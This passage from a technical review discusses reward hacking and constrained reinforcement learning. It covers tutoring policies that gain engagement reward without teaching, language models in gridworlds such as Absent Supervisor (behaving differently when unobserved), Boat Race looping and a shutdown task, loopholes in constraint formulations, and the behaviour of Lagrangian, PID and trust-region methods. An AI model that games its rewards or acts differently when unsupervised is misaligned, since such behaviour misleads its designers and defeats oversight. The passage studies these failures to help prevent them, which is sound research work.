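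| Version | Return | Share of decisions spent hacking | Steps that earned reward but taught nothing (discounted, at most 4.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.77 | 93% | 4.64 |
| Filtered at evaluation | 2.94 | 0% | 3.63 |
| Constrained | 3.54 | 30% | 2.59 |

The study counts the constrained tutor's higher return as an advantage over the filtered tutor. A tutor that never hacks earns 0.6 at each of five discounted steps, for a total return of 2.94, the same as the filtered tutor's. Each hack adds 0.4, so hacking at 30% of decisions adds about 0.6 over an episode, which accounts for the whole difference between the two tutors.

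The constrained tutor's lead in the last column is better justified. The filtered tutor could not hack, but it still spent about three quarters of its steps on lessons that taught nothing, probably because it repeated concepts the student already knew. The constrained tutor sometimes hacked but taught more, so counting only the forbidden action would rank the two tutors in the wrong order.

The study also proposes an index of reward hacking severity, which multiplies a policy's return by its violations, each as a fraction of the unconstrained learner's value. Sensibly, a policy scores high only if both its return and its violations are high. But an unconstrained learner with any violations, even rare ones, scores 1 by construction. The index also can't distinguish reward hacking from a penalty that is too low.

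The researchers also looked for the problem in logs from real tutoring platforms. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese site, 26.5% of the interactions they analysed were correct answers followed by no recorded gain in mastery. In XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform, the figure was 3.1%. The logs don't justify the researchers' description of this as reward hacking in deployed systems. A student who answers an easy question correctly produces the same record, and nothing in the logs shows a policy exploiting the gap between engagement and learning. The figures do show that students engage without learning often enough for a policy to exploit it.

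In simulators the researchers built from the two datasets, the constrained tutor earned 3.1% and 7.0% less engagement reward than the unconstrained one, while students' mastery gains per episode were 18% and 54% higher. This is encouraging, but the constrained tutor's constraints depended on mastery, so mastery was not a hidden score for it.

### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao converted the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models, with prompts that listed the available actions but did not mention goals or rewards. They interpret many of the failures as specification gaming. Some look less like specification gaming when one checks whether the observed reward favoured the behaviour.

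In the task Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a hazardous area. The observed reward penalizes that route only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalizes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, a gap that ignorance of the penalty explains better than reward hacking does. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, while a policy that exploited the reward would have taken the detour under supervision.

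Boat Race is meant to reward laps of a track. In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, collecting reward from the same arrow tile. Its average observed reward was 9.4, compared with 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also had the higher hidden score, 48.4 to 12.7. Because the same policy was better on both measures, this pair does not meet the formal definition of a hack. A third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0 when told to complete laps. Missing information therefore explains part of its low score, but not all of it, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps without that instruction.

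An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored a near-perfect 41.3 on a task that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed reward, which rose reliably, and hidden performance, which did not improve and sometimes got worse. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, finer assignment of credit to individual actions and a bonus for varied behaviour did not change this pattern. Only two of the four training tasks could show a widening gap, because the observed and hidden scores are identical in the other two, Distributional Shift and Island Navigation. Those two are also the only tasks on which the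 largest model was trained with three random seeds.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to exploration. The models can already do something that earns reward, so they settle on it before they find the safe alternative. If so, they may still not find it with longer training. But better exploration would only partly solve Absent Supervisor, because the short route earns more observed reward when the supervisor is away, and a perfect learner would take it.

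### Gaming a constraint

Constraints, like rewards, can have loopholes. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a popular method called *constraints as terminations*, which enforces limits by reducing future reward. On each step, the method divides the size of any violation by the largest recent violation of the same constraint, then multiplies the result by a cap to get a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If the robot breaks several constraints, the method uses the largest $\delta$. The learner then treats the episode as though it had ended with probability $\delta$, although the simulation continues. This multiplies the reward on that step and all later ones by $(1-\delta)$, so a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ removes a quarter of that reward.

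The gradual scale matters early in training. Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried ending all future reward at any violation, and their simulated four-legged robot learned nothing and finished with zero reward. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates something, so it never receives a useful signal. When the cap on most constraints rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, the robot learned to walk and exceeded its torque limit only 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method that also earned less reward.

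The method assumes that rewards are never negative. It penalizes a violation by multiplying the reward by a number below 1, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 5 points in penalties, for a net reward of −4. If the robot also breaks a constraint with $\delta = 0.8$, the net reward is multiplied by 0.2 and becomes −0.8, so the violation gains 3.2 points. A smaller $\delta$ can still matter because it also scales later rewards. If the expected future loss is 40 points, a single violation at $\delta = 0.25$ reduces it to 30.

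Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, analysed this problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity. Let $r^+$ be the task reward, $\psi$ a quantity the designer wants to keep low, such as power use, and $p$ its penalty weight. A violation changes the reward to

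$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - p\,\psi) = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,p\,\psi .$$

The penalty shrinks along with the task reward. Violent movements use a lot of power and also tend to break limits on torque and speed, so the discount applies just when the penalty should be large. At $\delta = 1$ the penalty disappears, and the robot receives the same reward for a small excess of power as for a huge one.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that the robot therefore gains twice from a violation, once from the task and once from the smaller penalty. This overstates the problem on steps where the task reward exceeds the penalties, because the scaling then removes more reward than penalty. The robot benefits from the scaling only if penalties outweigh the task reward, either now or later in the episode. This is common for an untrained robot, as the delivery robot's starting total of −35 illustrates, so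 the incentive is likely to be strongest early in training.

They fix this by making every reward term non-negative. Instead of subtracting points for power use, they add a reward proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a constant. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as power use rises, so a violation can only lower the total. The experiments compare policies trained with all, some or none of the constraints. They are not designed to compare this design with ordinary penalties, so the case for it rests on the algebra, which is convincing.

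Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) describe a separate weakness in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated spacecraft has to approach tumbling debris at about 0.1 metres per second, but should drift no faster than 0.01 while gripping it with two arms. If one constraint applies the grip limit throughout, every approach produces a violation of about 0.09, which becomes the scale for measuring other violations. A dangerous drift of 0.01 above the limit during the grip is then only 11% of the largest violation. With a cap of 0.25, $\delta$ is about 0.03, too small to have much effect.

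They split the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact. For the same drift, this raises $\delta$ to about 0.5. Most of the increase comes from giving the strict limit its own scale, and the rest from doubling its cap.

The same spacecraft could also have hacked its reward for closing the distance to the debris. It weighs 150 kilograms and the debris as little as 15, so it could reach out and pull the debris in. The designers anticipated this and disabled the arms at long range.

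### Ending an episode early

A simpler way to enforce a constraint is to stop the episode as soon as the robot breaks it. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that, for tasks without randomness, this leads to the same best policy as the original constrained problem if the reward for being stopped is low enough. If that reward is too high, the best policy may be to break the constraint deliberately to avoid negative rewards later in the episode.

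A guarantee that the best policy is safe does not extend to policies early in training. In one of their mazes, the robot loses 0.1 points per step for up to 32 steps and earns 30 points for each step it spends at the goal. A reward of 0 for being stopped would satisfy the theorem, because reaching the goal is worth hundreds of points. But a robot that has not yet found the goal would lose 3.2 points by wandering safely for all 32 steps and only 0.1 by stepping into lava on the first step, which stops it. To make wandering the better choice, the designer would have to set the reward for being stopped below about −3.1.

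Early stopping also distorts the safety record. In the version that Sun and colleagues used for their experiments, an episode ends at the first unsafe step, so it contains at most one. Suppose a robot commits 40 evenly spaced violations in a 1,000-step episode. If the episode stops at the first violation, after 25 steps, the recorded violations per episode fall from 40 to 1, even though the robot drives as before and still averages 0.04 violations per step.

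If the limit applies to cost per episode and the robot can end an episode itself, for instance by falling over, a constrained learner has an incentive to end episodes early. Sun and colleagues do not report a learner that did this, but the incentive follows from how the cost is counted. Reporting episode lengths and cost per step would reveal the behavior.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

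These cases support a general objection to constrained reinforcement learning that Ray and colleagues discuss in their Safety Gym paper. Designers often write rewards that look correct but aren't, and they can also get a constraint's cost function wrong. On this view, the problem of specifying what people want remains unsolved, and constraints only move it from the reward to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues answer that constraints are compatible with other approaches to the problem. Many researchers try to learn rewards from human judgements instead of writing them by hand, and the same techniques can learn cost functions. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating what a system should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one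 product is of little use for assembling another.

They offer this as a conjecture, and it is more plausible for some constraints than for others. A rule against hitting people carries over from task to task, but Osei's cost for covering dirt with a rug does not, because it penalizes one trick in one grid. A designer also has to know about the trick before writing the rule.

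## Constraints on average cost and how training enforces them

Even an accurate cost function has no effect until a training algorithm uses it. The most common algorithms turn the cost limit back into a penalty, but they set and adjust its size automatically during training. Others restrict how far each update can move the policy. With either approach, the cost incurred early in training depends on how quickly the algorithm responds when cost exceeds the limit.

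### A penalty that moves

The CMDP asks for the highest expected return $J_r(\pi)$ among policies whose expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most $d$. A classical technique combines the two quantities in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the Lagrange multiplier λ that minimizes $L$. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can lower $L$ indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy is under the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L$ equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore has the highest return among those that meet the limit, so it solves the CMDP.

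Algorithms approach this solution by alternating small steps. The policy step raises $L$. Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, this amounts to ordinary training on reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier step lowers $L$ by changing λ. The slope of $L$ with respect to λ is $-(J_c - d)$, so moving against it gives

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

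where η is a step size. The maximum stops λ from going negative, which would reward violations.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 10 violations per episode, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.005. The untrained robot commits 40 violations per episode, 30 over the limit, so each update adds 0.15 to λ. If the rate stays at 40, λ takes ten updates to reach 1.5, the break-even penalty between the safe and fast routes. With 30 episodes per update, the robot commits 12,000 violations by then, four times what the limit allows. Early training is almost unconstrained because, until λ reaches 1.5, the fast route still scores higher than the safe one even after the penalty.

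If the robot learns faster, λ can even take longer to reach 1.5. Suppose the robot has mastered the fast route by the fourth update, when λ is 0.6. Its overrun has then fallen to 10, so λ rises by only 0.05 per update and takes 18 more updates to reach 1.5.

The same rule can also get a robot that has stopped moving to drive again, which a fixed penalty cannot do. Standing still scores better than random driving whenever the penalty λ is above 0.125. If the robot is standing still when λ is 1.5, its cost is 10 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per update. After 28 updates, λ is 0.1 and random driving scores better than standing still.

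### What a constraint adds to a penalty

To use the final value of λ as a fixed penalty from the start, a designer would have to know that value before training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn reward. Adjusting a multiplier during training searches this range in a single run. It also lets the penalty change if conditions do, for instance if the delivery robot moves to the district where the break-even penalty is 2.5.

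There may also be no fixed penalty that makes the learner prefer the best policy that meets a constraint, as with the delivery robot's earlier limit of 5. With a limit of 10, the best policy takes each route in half of its episodes, earning 55 points from deliveries and committing exactly 10 violations on average. At a penalty of 1.5, the learner is still indifferent between this mixture and either route alone.

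*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in a very simple task. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss at every step, which splits the robot's time equally among the three places.

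Training could instead maximize a weighted sum of rewards, with a weight for each site and time at the base worth 1. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the best policy stays at that site forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic best policy, whereas a constrained problem often requires some randomness.

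This is a difficulty for the multiplier too, because each policy step trains on a fixed penalty. When λ is slightly below 1.5, the delivery robot takes the fast route at a cost of 20, so λ rises. Once λ is slightly above 1.5, the robot switches to the safe route, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls again. The robot keeps switching between the two routes, and its long-run average is the desired mixture.

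Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the policy is always the best one for the current λ and that some policy meets the constraints with some margin. The behaviour over the whole run then satisfies the constraints, and its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between a single measurement and its limit. If each of the delivery robot's episodes counts as one measurement, $B$ is 30 and the shortfall is at most 2.25 points out of 55.

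The theorem applies to the sequence of policies, not to any single policy. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy will get a robot that either commits 20 violations per episode or makes only 4 deliveries. One remedy is to store all past policies and pick among them at random, but this is impractical with large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes λ as an additional input, and keep updating λ after training ends. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met all four requirements.

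### Restricting each update

A multiplier reacts after the cost has gone over the limit. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. CPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which restricts each update to a set of policies similar to the current one, called the *trust region*. TRPO measures similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the situations that the current policy encounters. The divergence is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

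CPO adds the cost limit to this search. At each update it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted reward that satisfies both

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \text{predicted change in cost} \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and δ is the step size. The predictions come from data that the current policy has just collected, so CPO does not have to try the new policy first. It still uses multipliers to solve this smaller problem, but it calculates them afresh each time and does not carry them over.

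With a δ of 0.01, these steps are short. If a robot has one motor and the random noise on its command has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average command can shift by only about 0.07 per update. A policy far over the limit may therefore be unable to meet it in one update. In that case CPO makes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. For the untrained delivery robot, CPO's first updates concentrate on bringing the cost down from 40, whereas with a multiplier that begins at 0 the first updates concentrate on reward. The easiest way to lower the cost may be to drive less, so under CPO the robot could learn little about deliveries until its cost is near 10.

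Achiam and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cost after an update in which CPO does find an acceptable policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here γ discounts later costs, and ε concerns a single action: it is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking that action according to the new policy instead of the old one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is

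$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon .$$

Suppose the new policy is ten percentage points more likely to cause a single extra violation in one state, however rare. Then ε is at least 0.1 and the theorem allows an overrun of 140. But a robot that commits a violation on every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee here. It guarantees an overrun below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0007. The experiments in the paper used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the multiple of ε from 1,400 to about 5,600.

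The theorem shows why small steps help, but it is little help in predicting how safe a particular run will be. Achiam and colleagues considered a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy was, but they did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

CPO's experimental results were more encouraging than the theory. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks and close to it in the others. Training with an ordinary multiplier usually produced a safe policy in the end but often exceeded the limit along the way. In most tasks, however, CPO also used a second network to predict whether the robot was about to become unsafe. It counted the predicted risk as additional cost, which gave it a safety margin.

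### The Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, ran a much larger test of CPO and the multiplier on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that have constraints. These tasks combine three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box), each at two densities of hazards. They trained every algorithm on every task with three random seeds and the usual cost limit of 25. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, ten times as many as the other two robots.

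The results below are averages over all 18 tasks, with each number divided by the result for ordinary PPO. Return and overrun are measured at the end of training. The cost rate covers all violations during training. "Lagrangian" marks the versions with a multiplier.

| Measure | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
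| Overrun | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

The multiplier removed about 97% of PPO's final overrun, while CPO removed only about 41%. CPO kept far more of the return, but its policies broke the limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues blame the approximations in CPO's calculations and note that their result contradicts the original CPO paper. They also left out the network that predicted danger, and they think their tasks were harder than the earlier ones.

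The multiplier methods also use approximations, but errors in them probably matter less because λ accumulates measured overruns. If the policy keeps exceeding the limit for any reason, λ keeps growing until the cost comes down. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so an estimate that is consistently too optimistic can cause the same mistake every time.

PPO-Lagrangian reduced the final overrun to 2.6% of PPO's, but it reduced the cost rate, which covers the whole run, only to 24.5% of PPO's. Some of the remaining cost comes from unsafe steps that the limit permits, which the overrun does not count. The averages do not show how much of the rest came from early updates, before λ had grown.

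Results on the Doggo robot were much worse than the averages suggest. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.054, so both were safe mainly because they accomplished almost nothing. Ordinary PPO and TRPO could control the same robot well. CPO had a normalised return of 0.552, but its overrun of 1.065 was slightly worse than PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian did better on the Point robot, where it kept 0.565 of PPO's return with an overrun of 0.014.

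PPO earned its return partly by driving through hazards, and nobody knows the highest return possible within the limit, so a return of 0.24 does not mean that the multiplier lost three quarters of what a safe robot could earn. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that better settings may exist.

Achiam (2021) recalls in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym showed the limits of CPO. This prompted a return to the multiplier in the next project, which aimed to make it react faster.

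### Why the multiplier lags and overshoots

The multiplier is η times the sum of past overruns, except that it cannot go negative. Engineers call this *integral control*. It eventually removes a persistent error, but the multiplier responds to overruns that have already happened, and the policy then needs time to adjust to the new multiplier.

Suppose the delivery robot takes ten updates to change routes after λ crosses 1.5. On the fast route λ rises by 0.05 per update, so it reaches 2.0 before the robot switches. On the safe route it falls at the same rate and reaches 1.0 before the robot switches back. The cost then switches between 20 and 0 every 20 updates. λ peaks just as the cost drops below the limit, when such a high penalty is no longer needed.

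In real runs the delay can be far longer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary multiplier on their two-site task for 400,000 short episodes. Near the end, one site's multiplier crossed the switching point at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not change until about episode 390,000.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They also note that convergence proofs for multiplier methods have assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but this slow change allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

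Raising η speeds up the response, and in their tests this reduced the oscillations but also lowered the final return. With a large η, the balance between reward and cost jumped from one extreme to the other, so the robot could not learn the task steadily. Achiam and colleagues tried a high starting λ of 1,000 on two simple tasks, which kept the robot within the limit but could also greatly reduce its return. If λ has drifted down by the time the robot discovers a fast and dangerous behaviour, the lag reappears.

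The solution that Stooke and colleagues propose is *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control, a standard technique for thermostats and industrial machinery. They set

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current gap between cost and limit, $I$ is the running sum of those gaps (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary multiplier.

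If the delivery robot keeps $K_I = 0.005$ and adds $K_P = 0.05$, the first batch produces a λ of 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.65 instead of 0.15, which removes the ten-update wait. The proportional term also shrinks as the cost approaches the limit, so the penalty can start to fall before the cost reaches it. If the robot reacts to the sudden penalty by stopping, the proportional term becomes −0.5, which outweighs the accumulated 0.10 and returns λ to 0 at the next update.

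The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose a robot on the safe route starts cutting corners and its cost rises from 0 to 8. An ordinary multiplier would still be falling, because 8 is below the limit of 10. With $K_D = 0.05$, the derivative term adds 0.4 to λ in response to the increase.

Large multipliers can also make the policy change too abruptly, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1.5, for example, reward has a weight of 40% and cost has a weight of 60%. They tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks that together covered all three robots. It reduced the total overrun during training on every task, as long as $K_I$ was below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

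### Newer multipliers and mixed evidence

A more recent design borrows another technique from control engineering, *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, make two changes to PID. They estimate how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning, and adjust λ to cancel it. They also replace the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually. If the initial cost $J_c(0)$ is steady, the target after time $t$ is

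$$r(t) = d + \bigl(J_c(0) - d\bigr)(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. For the delivery robot, with $c = 0.1$ and one unit of time per update, the target is 40 at first, about 32 after ten updates and about 11 after fifty.

So the method deliberately tolerates overruns early in training, in the hope that fewer swings later will more than make up for them. Zhang and colleagues measured results during training on tasks from OmniSafe, a newer collection of safe reinforcement learning software, using five seeds for their main learning curves. Their violation rate evidently measures how often the cost exceeded the limit, not the share of unsafe steps. The table shows this rate, with the average cost in brackets.

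| Learner and multiplier | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 68% (43.4) | 81% (54.2) |
| PPO, PID | 62% (33.7) | 72% (49.0) |
| PPO, ADRC | 42% (29.2) | 47% (30.1) |
| TRPO, ordinary | 55% (31.0) | 64% (43.7) |
| TRPO, PID | 45% (25.8) | 49% (30.9) |
| TRPO, ADRC | 29% (20.5) | 34% (22.0) |

ADRC did best in every pairing, but even its best version was over the limit for more than a quarter of training. The paper's headline figure is a reduction in violations of up to 74%, but across these two tasks and the four learners tested on both, the largest reduction relative to the ordinary multiplier was about 50%. DDPG and TD3, two learners that reuse old experience, benefited much less on RacecarGoal, where the rate fell from 71% to 68% for DDPG and from 75% to 71% for TD3.

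The new method also needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied one of its settings with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20% at a value of 0.01, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1. All three rates were lower than PID's 79% in that comparison, but the 50-point gap between the best and worst settings was far larger than the 5-point gap between PID and the ordinary multiplier, which had 84%. The gradual target appears to matter a great deal, since the rate rose from 33% to 65% without it.

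Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a car-navigation task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint. But the highest 1% of costs began at 83 with PID, compared with 64 with the ordinary multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also say that PID often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice.

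These findings are compatible with the original ones. Stooke and colleagues showed that PID works over a wide range of settings, which helps someone who cannot run a search, but it may offer much less to someone who has already found a good η. The ADRC results show that the choice of task and learner also matters, so a claim that one multiplier is safer than another needs support from several tasks and several learners.

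### Keeping the trust region inside the limit

Work on trust regions continued after CPO's difficulties in Safety Gym. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) argue in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO overshoots its cost limit partly because the limit has no effect until the policy is close to it. By then, a small error in the estimated cost is enough to push the policy over it. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies so that any policy at the limit is infinitely far away. A trust region of finite size then contains only safe policies.

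The additional distance depends on the margin, which is the limit minus the expected cost. Let $m$ be the current policy's margin and $m'$ the new policy's. With a logarithmic barrier, one of the options in the paper, the definition simplifies to

$$D = \frac{m}{m'} - 1 - \ln\frac{m}{m'} .$$

This term is zero when the margins are equal and grows without bound as $m'$ approaches zero. C-TRPO multiplies it by a weight β, adds the usual KL divergence and requires the total to be at most δ. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin, so the largest allowed increase in cost shrinks as the policy approaches the limit. If the limit is 10, one update could raise a delivery robot's cost from 5 to at most about 5.6, or from 9 to at most about 9.1.

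If the algorithm could calculate all this exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never exceed the limit. In practice, it has to estimate the expected cost from a batch of episodes, and it cannot measure a new policy's cost until that policy has run. Milosevic and colleagues therefore approximate the distance, and errors can still push the policy over the limit. In their experiments, the method produced smaller overruns than common alternatives, with competitive returns. These results support the design, although the idealised theory predicts no overruns.

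The need for a safe start is a bigger problem for early training. The untrained delivery robot has a cost of 40, so it has no margin and the new distance is undefined. As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, C-TRPO then does what CPO does and switches to a recovery step that minimises cost within an ordinary trust region. The theory does not cover the violations that occur while the cost falls from 40 to 10. To avoid them, the designer has to supply a safe initial policy, for example by training the network to imitate a hand-written controller that follows the safe route. A policy of standing still would also be safe, but the robot would then have to learn to make deliveries from that starting point.

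### Predicting costs before incurring them

All the methods so far learn about cost by running a policy and recording the cost it incurs. Ray and colleagues expected algorithms with a memory or a model of their surroundings to do better, since these can evaluate some dangerous actions without taking them. But if the model is wrong, a policy that looks safe in it may be unsafe in reality.

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows for these errors by adding a margin to the costs its model predicts, with a larger margin where the model is less certain. If the model predicts 6 violations for a delivery route and the margin is 5, the route counts as 11 and fails a limit of 10. CAP also adjusts the weight of the margin by comparing the limit with the costs the robot actually incurs, much as a multiplier adjusts its penalty. If the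 margin is at least as large as the model's error, every policy that meets the limit with the margin added also meets the real limit, including policies used during training.

Ma and colleagues reported fewer violations during training than with earlier methods, and their robots learned from less experience. But the guarantee depends on estimating the model's error well, which is hardest at the start, when the robot has collected almost no data. A large initial penalty may rule out every route that earns reward, while a small one lets the robot act on predictions it has barely tested.

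## Compliance on average and compliance in every episode

When a multiplier makes the delivery robot alternate between its two routes, the robot meets its limit of 10 violations on average, but half of its policies exceed that limit. Whether such a run counts as safe depends on how one adds up the overruns.

### Two ways to add up overruns

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, defined two totals. Suppose the robot trains for $K$ episodes and runs the policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. The *weak regret* for the constraint is

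$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr),$$

and the *strong regret* is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

In the weak total, a policy that stays below the limit offsets one that exceeds it, an effect Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. The strong total counts only the amounts above the limit, so this cancellation can't occur.

If the delivery robot's cost alternates between 20 and 0 for 1,000 episodes, half the episodes add 10 to the weak total and half subtract 10, so the weak total ends at zero. The strong total counts only the additions, so it ends at 500 × 10, or 5,000.

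Reward regret also has a weak and a strong total. The best policy within the limit earns 55 points from deliveries, while the fast route earns 70 and the safe one 40. The robot's weak reward regret is therefore zero, and its strong reward regret is 500 × 15, or 7,500. A robot can beat the best acceptable policy only by exceeding the limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves, in a simpler setting where each round is a single choice, that the extra reward is at most the overrun multiplied by λ\*, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. For the delivery robot, λ\* is 1.5, and the fast route earns exactly 15 extra points for its overrun of 10.

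### Why the latest policy keeps missing the limit

Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak guarantees for methods that use a multiplier. They suspected that the fault lay in the methods and not in their proof. The delivery robot shows why. Let $x$ be the probability that it takes the fast route. The Lagrangian is then

$$L(x,\lambda) = 40 + 30x - \lambda\,(20x - 10),$$

and its solution is $x = 1/2$, $\lambda = 1.5$. Because each reacts late to the other, $x$ and λ circle this solution without settling on it. Their average over many cycles approaches the solution, but the latest policy need not. A method has *last-iterate convergence* if the latest policy's overrun and its shortfall in reward both shrink to zero.

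Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, stop the circling with *regularisation*, which adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ sets the strength of both terms. The entropy term rewards the robot for keeping both routes in use, so $x$ responds gradually to λ and doesn't jump to 0 or 1. The other term changes the multiplier's update to

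$$\lambda \leftarrow (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d),$$

with λ kept between zero and a maximum. Each update now shrinks λ slightly, so old overruns gradually lose their influence. With small enough steps, the circles become spirals that close in on a single point.

The multiplier stops changing when $J_c - d = \tau\lambda$, so the cost settles slightly above the limit $d$. With τ at 0.1 and λ near 1.5, the delivery robot settles at a cost of 10.15, which is 0.15 over its limit. A smaller τ brings the cost closer to the limit but damps the oscillation less, so training takes longer to settle.

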